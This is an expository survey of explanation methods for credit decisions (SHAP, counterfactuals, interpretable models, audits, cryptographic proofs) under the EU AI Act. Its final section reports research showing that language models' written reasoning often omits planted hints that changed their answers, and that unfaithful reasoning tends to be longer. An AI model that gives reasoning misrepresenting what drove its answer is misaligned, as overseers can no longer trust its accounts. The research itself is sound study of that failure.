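In the loan model, the simplest way to learn what savings would do is to run the model again with S = 1. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) extends this point well beyond the loan model, to attribution methods that, like SHAP, divide up the whole output and treat sums of models consistently. For moderately rich classes of model, such as neural networks, a person who uses these attributions to predict how the model behaves can do no better than random guessing. This applies to predicting the effect of small changes, spotting a reliance on irrelevant features and advising an applicant on how to get a different decision. For a clearly defined question, running the model repeatedly can work better.

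The applicant usually cannot run the model. She has her score and the explanation, and other models could have produced the same ones. Compare the bank's model with a second model that someone could have built from the same two inputs:

| Case | Bank's model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither job nor savings | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Savings only | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Job only (the applicant) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
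| Job and savings | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The second model gives the same average (0.475), the same SHAP values for her (+0.1875 and −0.1625) and the same counterfactual (acquire savings). But if she saves and then loses her job, the second model scores her 0.7 and she gets the loan. She cannot tell from her score, SHAP values and counterfactual which model the bank uses.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, turned this kind of comparison into a general test. The test starts with the class of models that the recipient considers possible, such as all decision trees, and keeps those that give her the score she received. It then removes those that would not have produced the explanation she received. The explanation is informative if the remaining models form a strictly less complex class than before the explanation. Complexity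 here means Rademacher complexity, which is how closely, on average, the best model in the class can match random labels of +1 and −1 attached to a random sample of cases. If the class matches random labels just as well after the explanation as before it, she has learned nothing substantial about how the model treats anyone else.

An explanation can be perfectly faithful without ruling out any model, as when a bank "explains" a score of 0.5 by stating that the score was 0.5.

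Günther and colleagues proved results for several methods. A gradient explanation shows how steeply the score rises or falls as each input changes from the applicant's value, and LIME approximates this. An anchor is a rule, such as "applicants without savings are refused", together with its precision, which is the share of people meeting the rule's condition who get the same decision as the applicant.

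| Explanation | Uninformative if the recipient knows only that the model is | Informative if she also knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any function smooth enough to have a slope everywhere | The slopes are limited in size and change slowly |
| SHAP values | A decision tree of any depth, or a sum of such trees with one input each | The model is a single tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has limited depth |
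| Counterfactual from a local search | Any continuous function, or a tree of any depth | The tree has limited depth, or the score changes no faster than a known rate and she has the counterfactual's score |

An applicant's SHAP values depend on the model's average output and on its output for people who match her exactly on at least one input. When inputs such as income can take any value, a random sample will almost surely contain nobody who matches her exactly on any of them. A tree of unlimited depth can put each person in the sample in a separate tiny branch and give them any score, while the rest of the tree keeps her SHAP values unchanged. Her explanation is therefore compatible with any treatment of the people in the sample. Collecting more such explanations does not help, because each is uninformative.

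Some guarantees make an explanation informative even for a complex model, because they extend it from one input to a region of inputs. If an anchor has no exceptions, the recipient knows the decision for everyone who matches the rule. In the loan model, "no savings, so refusal" is such an anchor and covers half of all applicants. A gradient becomes informative if the provider guarantees that it changes slowly within a stated distance and that the model's slopes are limited. A counterfactual becomes informative if the provider guarantees that it is the nearest one, since everyone closer to the applicant must then receive her decision. However, Artelt and colleagues showed that this last guarantee is hard to give, at least for yes/no inputs.

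Günther and colleagues argue that the quality of explanation methods cannot be judged one case at a time, because these methods work by probing the model on other inputs. This is their reply to the objection that an explanation only has to account for one decision, not show how the model treats other people. The reply is persuasive for an auditor looking for a pattern, and for an applicant who plans to reapply when her circumstances have changed. It is weaker for a regulator who only wants to know whether the bank named a factor that really lowered this applicant's score.

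The test also classes an explanation only as informative or not, and Günther and colleagues do not yet have a measure of how much an explanation reveals. Real models have limited depth, so an explanation may count as informative to someone who knows the limit, even if it adds very little. With two yes/no inputs, for example, SHAP values let the applicant work out that savings would bring her score to at least 0.7, if she knows how the inputs are distributed and that scores lie between 0 and 1.

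They still find it hard to imagine that current methods are appropriate under Article 86 of the AI Act. This conclusion is stronger than the mathematics supports, because the article requires an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which a bank can partly describe without any of these methods. A bank that offers only SHAP values as its explanation has a weaker case that it complies.

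### Explanation Cards

Most of the same researchers have since proposed a remedy, in which the provider tests what a recipient may infer and writes the answer next to the explanation. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, start from a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and advises her to raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to earn a little more and save $5,000 a year, so she will be 34 when she reapplies. Her plan rests on assumptions that the advice does not guarantee:

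- **Monotonicity:** a balance above $14,000 will do at least as well as $14,000 exactly.
- **Stability of the counterfactual:** the advice will still hold when her age and other details have changed a little.
- **Stability around the input:** people much like her would get the same refusal and could follow the same advice, which she may also take for granted.

A card replaces these assumptions with tested statements. The provider looks for a region of stability, a range for each input within which the model approves everyone. In the two-input loan model, this region contains only people with both a job and savings, so a card would have to state that the advice fails if the applicant loses her job. Günther and colleagues proved that a counterfactual with a region of stability around it, or around the applicant's position, is informative for any continuous model. Monotonicity alone does not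 make a counterfactual informative, because a guarantee about one input with all others held exactly fixed almost never applies to another real person.

One example of a loan card uses German credit data from the time of the Deutsche Mark. The model has refused an applicant without savings, and the card's advice is to open a savings account and put at least 100 marks in it. The advice holds for any larger amount, provided she does not open a checking account. Her housing and other loans make no difference, but a change in her job or number of dependants might. The card adds that applicants under the age of 26.5 with no checking account and savings below 100 marks get the same decision and advice. The condition about the checking account saves her from a mistake and shows a regulator something odd about the model that the counterfactual alone would have hidden.

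The models behind this card and the paper's other counterfactual card, on predicting income, are both single decision trees. The provider can read the region of stability directly from the tree because each branch consists of conditions such as "savings of at least 100 marks". A bank that uses hundreds of trees together would need another way to find the region. If the model is one small tree, the bank could simply show the applicant the branch that led to her refusal.

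In the other main example, a doctor uses a model to predict heart disease, and SHAP gives a 43-year-old patient a value of −0.22 for age. The doctor may plot many patients' SHAP values for age to judge whether the model would rate this patient as riskier if he were older, but the plot can mislead. For one patient, Günther and colleagues found that the plot rose with age while the model's prediction for him fell. This can happen because a change in age can also alter the SHAP values of other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise, which the plot for age does not show.

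The loan model shows the same effect. When the applicant acquires savings, the SHAP value for savings rises from −0.1625 to +0.1625, which accounts for 0.325 of the 0.4 increase in her score. The other 0.075 appears as an increase in the SHAP value for her job, although her job has not changed. This cannot happen in an additive model, whose score is a sum of separate terms for each input. Each SHAP value in such a model is the input's term minus that term's average, so when one input changes, its SHAP value changes by exactly as much as the score. If the loan model had no interaction term, the SHAP value for savings would be −0.05 for applicants without savings and +0.05 for those with them, and acquiring savings would raise any applicant's score by 0.1.

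Few complex models are additive overall, but some are nearly additive within a group of similar people. Günther and colleagues show that if, within the group, each input's SHAP value has a variance of at most ε when that input is held fixed, then an additive model can reproduce the original with a mean squared error of at most d²ε, where d is the number of inputs. With 10 inputs the bound is 100ε, so it is useful only if each SHAP value depends very little on the other inputs.

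The heart-disease card applies the idea to the patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data. It shows their SHAP values for age, with two dotted lines marking the largest and smallest change in prediction that a different age would cause for anyone in the group. The doctor can roughly read the effect of age off the plot only if the lines are close together. With the same model, they were close together for one patient and far apart for another, so a doctor needs a new card for each case. The neighbours in this example are also only loosely similar, since their ages range from 29 to 62.

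Nobody has yet tested the cards on users. Günther and colleagues leave it to future work to study which conclusions people draw from an explanation and whether a card prevents the wrong ones. They concede that the SHAP card is more technical than the loan card. They suggest that providers could supply cards to help deployers interpret a system's output, as Article 13 of the AI Act requires, and that deployers could then use the cards to write explanations under Article 86.

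### Matching methods to the AI Act

The AI Act does not name any explanation method. To work out which methods fit it best, Sovrano and colleagues translated three groups of duties into properties that an explanation must have. These duties concern instructions for deployers (Article 13), human oversight (Article 14), and the provider's technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV).

| Property | Article 86 | Articles 13–14 | Article 11 and Annex IV |
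|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: names only factors that mattered | Required | Preferable | Required |
| Faithfulness: omits no factor that mattered | Required | Required | Required |
| Faithfulness: covers the model's full rationale | Not required | Required within reason | Required |
| Robustness: similar cases get similar explanations | Required | Required | Required |
| Robustness: resists manipulation | Partly required | Required | Required |
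| Complexity: gives few factors | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Complexity: gives fine detail | Not required | Not required | Required |

They then rated ten widely used methods from 1 to 5 on each property and averaged the ratings, giving less weight to properties that are only preferable or partly required. Under Article 86, SHAP scores 1.00 for faithfulness, 0.80 for robustness and 0.60 for complexity, for an overall score of 0.80. Anchors scores 0.68, and RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP to build if-then rules, scores 0.67. By the same formula, DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals, also scores 0.67, and LIME scores lowest at 0.40. SHAP also scores highest for the other duties, with 0.84 for Articles 13 and 14 and 0.76 for the technical documentation.

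The legal analysis by Sovrano and colleagues is useful because it shows that one explanation cannot meet every legal duty. An applicant needs a few factors that explain her own case, whereas the documentation must describe the whole model in detail before anyone applies. The ranking of methods is much less reliable. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the researchers revised every one after reviewing the literature. The order stayed the same when they varied the legal weights, but that test did not vary the ratings. They describe the scores as a guide to promising methods, not as proof of compliance.

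Some of the ratings also conflict with the evidence on Explanation Cards. SHAP gets 4 out of 5 for stability, but in one heart-disease example, patients of nearly the same age had SHAP values for age with opposite signs. SHAP's perfect rating for faithfulness is easier to defend if it means that SHAP divides up the model's score correctly. The rating does not mean that an applicant could use her SHAP values to predict what the model would do next.

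### The case for interpretable models

Sovrano and colleagues left out models that are interpretable in themselves, which Rudin considers the better choice for high-stakes decisions. She argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere would itself be the model, and nobody would need the original. A readable substitute that matches the black box's decisions for 90% of people misdescribes its decisions for the other 10%.

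A formula that closely approximates a model's outputs can still mislead people about how the model works. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a formula that included race and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin objects that race correlates with age and criminal history, so the formula could match COMPAS even if COMPAS depends on race only through those correlations.

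Her argument applies best to explanations that stand in for the whole model. A SHAP value or a counterfactual is a narrower claim and can be exactly true, as both are in the loan model, but little follows from it about other cases. An interpretable model avoids this problem too, because anyone who has it can work out the result for every other case.

COMPAS also illustrates Rudin's claim that a readable model need not be less accurate. It uses more than 130 inputs, so if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. The program CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. CORELS produced a list from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts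 an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its false positive and false negative rates are similar to those of COMPAS.

Readable results can help improve a model. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Reading the results let the team correct faults in the data, which helped more than switching algorithms.

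She admits that interpretable models take expertise and computing effort to build, and that companies can earn more from secret ones. Judging by its documentation, COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it. One of her proposals, modest enough for a regulator to adopt, would require a company that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

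Others think her rule is too restrictive. Ribeiro and colleagues agree that interpretable models are sometimes as accurate as others, but think that using only interpretable models is often a severe limitation. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* states that interpretable models cannot adequately handle many interesting real problems. It cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque.

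### What readable models cost in accuracy

Later evidence mostly supports Rudin for data in tables, such as loan applications, but how much performance a readable model loses varies with the task. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven such datasets using the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect predictions. The table below compares the best black box with the better of two traditional readable models, a decision tree and logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs).

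| Dataset | Best black box | Better traditional readable model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CR | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.015 |
| CH | 0.751 | 0.735 | 0.016 |
| AD | 0.815 | 0.787 | 0.028 |
| SB | 0.957 | 0.921 | 0.036 |
| CA | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.042 |
| CO | 0.942 | 0.844 | 0.098 |
| GE | 0.638 | 0.448 | 0.190 |

A lender could reasonably accept the loss on the first three datasets in exchange for a model that it can explain exactly, but not on the last. The paper's new model, a neural network that its designers class as fully interpretable, reaches 0.634 on that dataset and nearly closes the gap. Accuracy scores do not measure how well a loan officer could follow the model.

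The best-known modern candidate is the explainable boosting machine, an additive model that learns a curve for each input and often a surface for selected pairs of inputs. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes its accuracy as comparable to that of leading black-box models. The machine's explanations of individual decisions are exact, because the score is the sum of the contributions listed. The two-input loan model has this form, with one term for the job, one for savings and one for the pair. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* includes explainable boosting machines among the models that American lenders could use.

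Additive models remain competitive on tables of data, especially small ones, but fall behind when the outcome depends on many inputs acting together, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026). *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For yes/no predictions, such as whether a borrower will default, it found no stable ranking and no property of the data that reliably pointed to the best method, so a lender cannot easily predict which readable model will suit its own data. The comparison did not include black boxes, so it does not show how much accuracy, if any, a lender loses by choosing a readable model. But a company cannot show that it needs a black box by reporting that one readable model did badly, since another might have done better.

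### Where readability stops helping

Additive models have a readable form, but Koike (2026), in *BAM*, points out that the surfaces they learn for pairs of inputs are often too irregular for an expert to check against what is known about the field. He restricts each surface to a single smooth bump. On six datasets, the simpler model was about as accurate as additive models without pairs and came close to those with unrestricted pairs. An auditor should therefore ask to see the curves and surfaces rather than accept "additive" as a sufficient description. The theorem on SHAP values supports the same conclusion. Each value from an additive model is exact, but if the curves can have any shape, one applicant's values reveal nothing about the next applicant's, so an auditor needs the published curves to learn about those.

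A readable model can also be unjust. The Florida rule list predicts that a 19-year-old man with no criminal record will be arrested, but it does not predict this for a woman of the same age and record. Anyone can read the rule, and the man's lawyer can challenge it directly, which is an advantage over a secret score. But the rule's clarity and accuracy do not justify holding a defendant's sex against him, or show that arrests are a fair measure of crime.

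Rudin's choice between a black box and an equally accurate interpretable model does not exist for large language models, because no interpretable model can read and write free text nearly as well. A bank can limit the problem by using a language model to extract facts from an applicant's documents and a published scorecard to score them. An applicant who was refused could then check the arithmetic line by line. But if the language model had misread her employment contract, the scorecard would accurately show how her score was calculated from incorrect information about her job.

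## How an outsider can check an explanation supplied by an interested party

If a bank uses a secret black-box model, a refused applicant can't redo the calculation and has only the explanation in the letter the bank sends her. How much anyone can find out about that explanation depends on whether they can see one letter, many people's letters, or the model itself.

### The conflict of interest

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) start from the motives of whoever supplies the explanation. An engineer debugging a model wants the most revealing explanation. A bank that has refused a loan has a reason to prefer an explanation the applicant cannot contest, because she may use it to challenge the refusal.

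The bank can also choose from many technically correct explanations, because a complex model has no single true reason for its output. The bank picks the model, the explanation method, the method's settings and the data it compares the applicant with. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP could still give a different explanation for each model when their predictions matched.

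The applicant sees only the explanation the bank sent, so she cannot tell why the bank chose that one. Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations are unsuited to the law's aims when the two sides' interests conflict.

In the two-input loan model, the applicant with a steady job but no savings scores 0.5. Her SHAP values compare her with a reference group. So far that group has been all applicants, but the bank could choose another.

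| Reference group | Group's average score | SHAP value for job | SHAP value for savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.475 | +0.1875 | −0.1625 |
| Successful applicants | 0.9 | 0 | −0.40 |
| Applicants without savings | 0.35 | +0.15 | 0 |

She has a job but no savings. Every successful applicant has both, so when she is compared with them, her job is assigned 0 and the whole gap of −0.40 is attributed to savings. Compared with applicants who have no savings, her job accounts for the whole difference of +0.15.

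All three rows are exact. The second shows the applicant what kept her from getting the loan, while a letter based on the third would list nothing against her. American lenders have a similar choice when they pick the principal reasons to list in a credit notice.

This argument makes an interested party's explanation weak evidence, though it may still be true. Some forms of explanation also leave the bank less choice about what to say. In the loan model, savings is the only input that could get the applicant approved if changed alone, so a bank that sends a single-input counterfactual has to name it. The bank would also breach the GDPR by describing a calculation it did not use, but that deters it only if someone can find out. Researchers have shown that companies can engineer explanations to hide a model's bias.

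### How much explanations vary in practice

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one explanation and against it according to another. The team then compared six methods. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings of the features for some defendants. In a separate survey, the team showed researchers and practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

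Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they measure different things. In the loan model, SHAP with all applicants as the reference group ranks the job first, while LIME with a narrow neighbourhood ranks savings first.

That defence does not cover a single method that can give different answers from run to run. SHAP software usually fills in missing inputs from a random sample of people. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeated the calculation for the same model and person with new samples of 100. With one type of neural network and data on 45,000 borrowers, the leading feature differed in 43% of pairs of runs. On two datasets of fewer than 1,000 people, the usual leading feature ranked first in about 96% of runs.

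Repeatable results can still be inaccurate. Replacing the random sample with a few cluster averages made the runs agree much better, but on the borrower data, the top three features then usually differed markedly from those computed with the full reference data. *Verified SHAP* (2026) offers a better remedy, an algorithm that computes either exact SHAP values for neural networks or provable bounds on them. The paper describes it as a first step towards exact computation.

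Results also depend on how engineers encode the data. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which age was the most important feature for one person when the software used exact ages, but fell to fifth place when it grouped ages into 12 bands, although the model was the same. In tests that also retrained the model, the rank of age moved by as many as 20 places. The dataset has only eight features, so a move that large is possible only if the ranking lists categories within a feature separately.

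In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) kept the model fixed, treated each feature as one entry, and found a less alarming pattern. He grouped ages into bands for 120 people in US census data and compared the resulting change in SHAP values with the change from rerunning SHAP alone. The typical change in the SHAP value for age was 2.4 to 59 times as large, depending on the bands, while the predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people. But the top three features typically stayed the same. A letter that lists three main factors may therefore stay the same under a change of encoding that would alter a letter giving exact numbers. Patel tested one model on one dataset, and he points out that banding also changes the age the model receives, so the change in SHAP values partly reflected a real difference in the input.

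### What one recipient can check

The applicant can compare the letter with her own file. If the bank's stated reason is that she has no savings, but she has $20,000 in an account, the bank has either used wrong data or given a wrong reason.

If the bank discloses her score and the reference group's average, she can also check that her SHAP values add up to the difference. This catches careless mistakes but little else. All three rows of the table above pass, and so would invented numbers with the right total. Patel found that the sums in his experiment were correct almost to the last digit the computer could store, but notes that the method guarantees this by construction and that it does not measure stability.

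A counterfactual explanation gives a refused loan applicant more to test. If the bank wrote that it would have approved her loan with more savings, she can save more and reapply. A second refusal with nothing else changed would show that either the explanation was false or the bank had changed its model, but she could not tell which, and she would have to save for months or years to run the test.

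She can also ask which method, settings, reference group and encoding the bank used. She could then interpret the numbers, although she would still be relying on the bank to answer truthfully.

### What many recipients can check together

If many applicants pool their data, decisions and explanations, they can look for contradictions. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) worked out how many applicants this takes. They treat an explanation as a region of similar people and a simple rule that predicts the decision for everyone in it, such as "applicants without savings are refused". The explanation's error is the share of people in the region for whom the rule's prediction differs from the actual decision. The auditor sees only a random sample of people, with their decisions and explanations, and wants to estimate how many explanations have an error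 above some tolerance γ.

The answer depends mainly on λ, the share of the population covered by the smallest region. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, a sufficient number of answers is

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

where ε₁ is the permitted relative imprecision in the tolerance and ε₂ the permitted error in the final estimate. With all three set at 0.1, the formula gives about 20,000 if the smallest region covers half of all applicants, and about 10 million if it covers one in a thousand. A better auditing method would not help much. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that for any method there are models and explanations that require a number of answers roughly proportional to 1/λ.

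The region an explanation covers can be extremely small when a model has many inputs. In an example that researchers constructed with *d* inputs, any explanation that uses a straight-line rule within a ball around certain people either is wrong for at least a sixth of the people in its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population. With 20 inputs, that is less than one person in a billion. The problem may be less severe in real loan data, and the researchers accept that rules such as anchors can be open to audit when a table has few columns.

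Refuting a rule that supposedly has no exceptions is much easier than estimating error rates. If a bank says it refuses every applicant without savings, one approved applicant without savings disproves the claim. But the people most likely to pool their letters are those the bank refused, and none of them can be the counterexample, so they need some approved applicants to join them.

SHAP values give a group even less to check. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg had to leave them out of their analysis because SHAP does not specify a region where the explanation applies or a rule that holds there. A provider can make checking easier by stating where its explanation holds, because a single counterexample from that region would then refute the claim. Günther and colleagues propose this with their Explanation Cards.

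An explanation that passes a pooled check may still mislead, because the check shows only that the rules match the decisions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users cannot guarantee that a provider is trustworthy, and that an auditor needs more access to the model.

### What statistical detection can establish

An auditor can also detect a misleading explanation of a whole model by pooling the decisions people received. *Washing The Unwashable*, by Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, proposes a test in which people who suspect discrimination give an auditor their data and the decisions they received. The company must then supply a readable substitute for its black box. For each group, such as men and women, the auditor measures how often the substitute approves people the company approved, and how often it approves people the company refused. Clear differences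 in these rates between groups suggest that the substitute misrepresents how the company treats them.

The measured difference was much larger for deliberately misleading substitutes than for honest ones. Companies that knew about the test and tried to pass it could no longer hide the bias well, because their substitutes' approval rates still differed by more than 10 percentage points between the groups.

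The test cannot prove intent, because even a substitute built in good faith usually understates bias. Suppose a bank approves 60% of men and 40% of women. In both groups, the substitute approves 90% of the applicants the bank approved and 10% of those it refused. It therefore approves 58% of men and 42% of women, which shrinks the gap from 20 percentage points to 16. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues proved that some understatement is unavoidable whenever the black box treats the groups unequally and the substitute is imperfect.

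The auditor must also know which group each person belongs to, and the result doesn't show whether one applicant's letter is true. The approval rates in the pooled decisions, 60% for men and 40% for women, are more direct evidence about discrimination. But people who come forward because they suspect discrimination may not be typical applicants, so an auditor would want the bank's full records before relying on those rates.

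### Testing the model directly

Bordt and colleagues extend this point to any examiner who can run the model on inputs of her choice. She needs that access even to check whether the explanations relate to the model at all. They argue that once she has it, she should ignore the explanations and test the decisions. She could, for instance, run the model on her own set of applicants and compare approval rates.

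*XAudit* (2022) provides a partial answer. In its experiments, explanations considerably reduced the average number of times an auditor had to query a model, though the theoretical benefit varied greatly between methods. The paper left approximate or incorrect explanations to later work, so its results do not extend to a bank that may be misleading the auditor. The advice of Bordt and colleagues is safer for auditing such a bank.

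Bordt and colleagues go too far in calling the explanations useless at that point. A regulator that enforces a duty to give accurate reasons has to examine those reasons, because the bank's letter may itself violate the duty. The regulator can increase the applicant's savings in the model's input, see whether her score rises, and compare the result with what the bank told her. Bordt and colleagues accept that such tests can resemble explanation methods, but they think it matters that the examiner designs and runs them. In the EU, an authority or court can obtain material for these tests that the applicant may not see.

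### Fixing the method and reference data in advance

A regulator can remove some of the bank's freedom by making it specify the method, the settings, the encoding, the reference group and the way it draws random samples before it receives any applications. An examiner who has the model and the stored reference data could then repeat the calculation and should get the same explanation.

If the bank has committed to comparing refused applicants with successful ones, it cannot switch the comparison group to applicants without savings when that would produce a more convenient letter. It could still have picked a convenient group at the outset, but it would then have to use that group for everyone, and critics could challenge the choice openly. A regulator could also set the group. For a person asking why she was refused, successful applicants are the natural comparison.

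Fixing the random sample makes the result repeatable, but the fixed sample may be unrepresentative. Hwang, Lee and colleagues recommend running the calculation several times and reporting how much the results vary. A bank could, for example, name only factors that rank near the top in nearly every run. Hwang, Bell and colleagues want audits to cover data preparation too, since an auditor who receives only the prepared data cannot see how the choice of age bands affected the result.

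None of this makes one explanation the correct one. The bank can also still choose among equally accurate models, and an examiner would struggle to argue that the bank should have trained a different one.

### Proving an explanation without revealing the model

An applicant needs access to the model to repeat the calculation, and the bank may refuse to give it. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to let her check the calculation without that access. Like the sealed rule of Kroll and colleagues, the system relies on a cryptographic commitment, in this case to a secret model. It adds a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The system works with LIME and has four stages.

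1. **Commitment.** Before any applications arrive, the bank commits to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. The model's general design is public. The bank either publishes the settings for LIME or commits to them too, along with a secret random number.

2. **Computation.** The applicant submits her data and a random number of her own. The software combines the two random numbers to generate altered copies of her data, so neither side can pick favourable ones. The bank runs the model on her data and on the copies, and fits LIME's linear formula to the results.

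3. **Proof.** The bank produces a proof that it generated the copies correctly, ran the committed model on them and fitted the formula properly. Proving every step of the fitting would be slow. Instead, the proof uses a second calculation that gives a lower limit on the error of any possible formula. If the bank's formula has an error within a small margin of that limit, no other formula can be much better.

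4. **Verification.** The applicant's software checks the proof against the commitment. If the bank used other weights or altered the explanation, the check will fail except with negligible probability.

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three standard datasets, two of them about credit. With 300 altered copies per person and a small neural network, a proof took about 1.2 minutes to produce and 0.11 seconds to check, and took up about 10 kilobytes. A variant that first looks for a nearby case with the opposite decision took almost five minutes. They used a server with 64 processors but did not explicitly split the work among them. At 1.2 minutes per proof, a bank that refused 1,000 people a day would need about 20 hours of computing a day on such a machine. That is feasible, but the networks tested had only two layers of 16 units and the random forests only five or six trees. Rounding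 the networks' weights to suit the proof software also reduced accuracy by about one percentage point.

*ZK-Value* (2026) uses similar proofs to certify Shapley-style scores for how much each training record is worth. These scores could matter to someone selling data, but they would not explain a refusal.

An ExpProof proof links an explanation to a committed model and its prediction, but it does not show that the bank acted on that prediction. A loan officer may have overruled it, or the bank may have used another model for the real decision and run the committed one only to answer requests. If the bank has published its threshold, a proved score above it would at least expose a refusal that the model's score does not explain. Otherwise, someone has to compare the commitment with tamper-evident records of the decision. Applicants must also be able to confirm that they all received the same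 commitment, or the bank could use a different model for each applicant.

The proof shows that the bank ran LIME correctly with the stated settings, but the explanation still depends on the width of the neighbourhood.

A valid proof also does not show that the decision was fair, since a bank can commit to a discriminatory model and explain it accurately. Yadav and colleagues warn that a company could train a biased model so that its explanations look harmless, and that preventing this would require a separate proof of how the company trained the model. Other researchers have built zero-knowledge proofs that a secret model meets a chosen measure of fairness. Someone still has to decide which measure the law requires, and a model can satisfy that measure on average while treating one applicant unlawfully.

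## Explanations that language models give of their own decisions

Unlike a scoring model, a language model can write an explanation of its own output. Suppose the bank gives an applicant's whole file, including her letters and bank statements, to a language model that recommends approval or refusal. The bank can keep the reasoning the model wrote before its answer, ask the model for a rationale afterwards, or use other software to read the model's internal activity. These accounts differ in how closely they are tied to the computation that produced the recommendation.

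A language model produces text one word or word fragment at a time and computes each from all the text before it. Many current models write a long passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The answer can depend on that reasoning, but the model can also reach it directly from the material it was given, with little effect from the reasoning. Researchers measure the effect by altering the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning of Claude models short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that its influence on the answer varied substantially between tasks.

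A rationale that a bank requests after a language model has given its answer cannot have influenced that answer. The model can write an equally fluent rationale for an answer that someone else typed in. SHAP values must at least add up to the difference between an applicant's score and the average score, but no such rule ties a requested rationale to the model's output.

Internal readings start from activations, the long lists of numbers that a network computes while producing an answer. Software translates some of these into statements people can understand, such as "the applicant is a woman". Activations are part of the computation, so this is the most direct link of the three. But the translation may be wrong, and the model may not have used the information that the translation describes.

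### Testing written reasoning with planted hints

To test whether reasoning is faithful, researchers need to know something that influenced the answer, so they plant it. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, they count the hint as an influence and check whether the reasoning acknowledges it:

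faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to Young, they found that cues such as an answer attributed to an expert systematically shifted models' answers, but the models' reasoning never mentioned the cues. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so an auditor should not take length and detail as signs of honesty.

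In March 2026, Young published a larger test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. He asked each model 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs in total. The five kinds of text hint changed an answer to the suggested wrong one 10,276 times. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning behind each changed answer showed that it depended on the hint. It found that the reasoning did so in 69.7% of these cases, with rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not clearly more faithful.

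Young's second method searched the reasoning for telltale words such as "professor" and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to word search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
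| The question's data include an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods disagree most about the hint that gives a professor's opinion. The word search counts a mention of the professor as an acknowledgement even if the reasoning does not present his opinion as grounds for the answer. The wording of the hints also matters. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost double the 2025 figure. He attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. A regulator that required a model to be "90% faithful" would therefore also have to specify the hints and the judge.

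The test also counts every switch to the suggested option as an effect of the hint, although any change in wording might have caused some of them. Exam questions are very different from loan files, but the hints with the lowest rates are the ones most likely to have equivalents in an office. A note that a senior colleague favours refusal, or that the bank refused this applicant last year, could sway a model in a similar way, whereas few loan files contain anything comparable to a stolen answer key.

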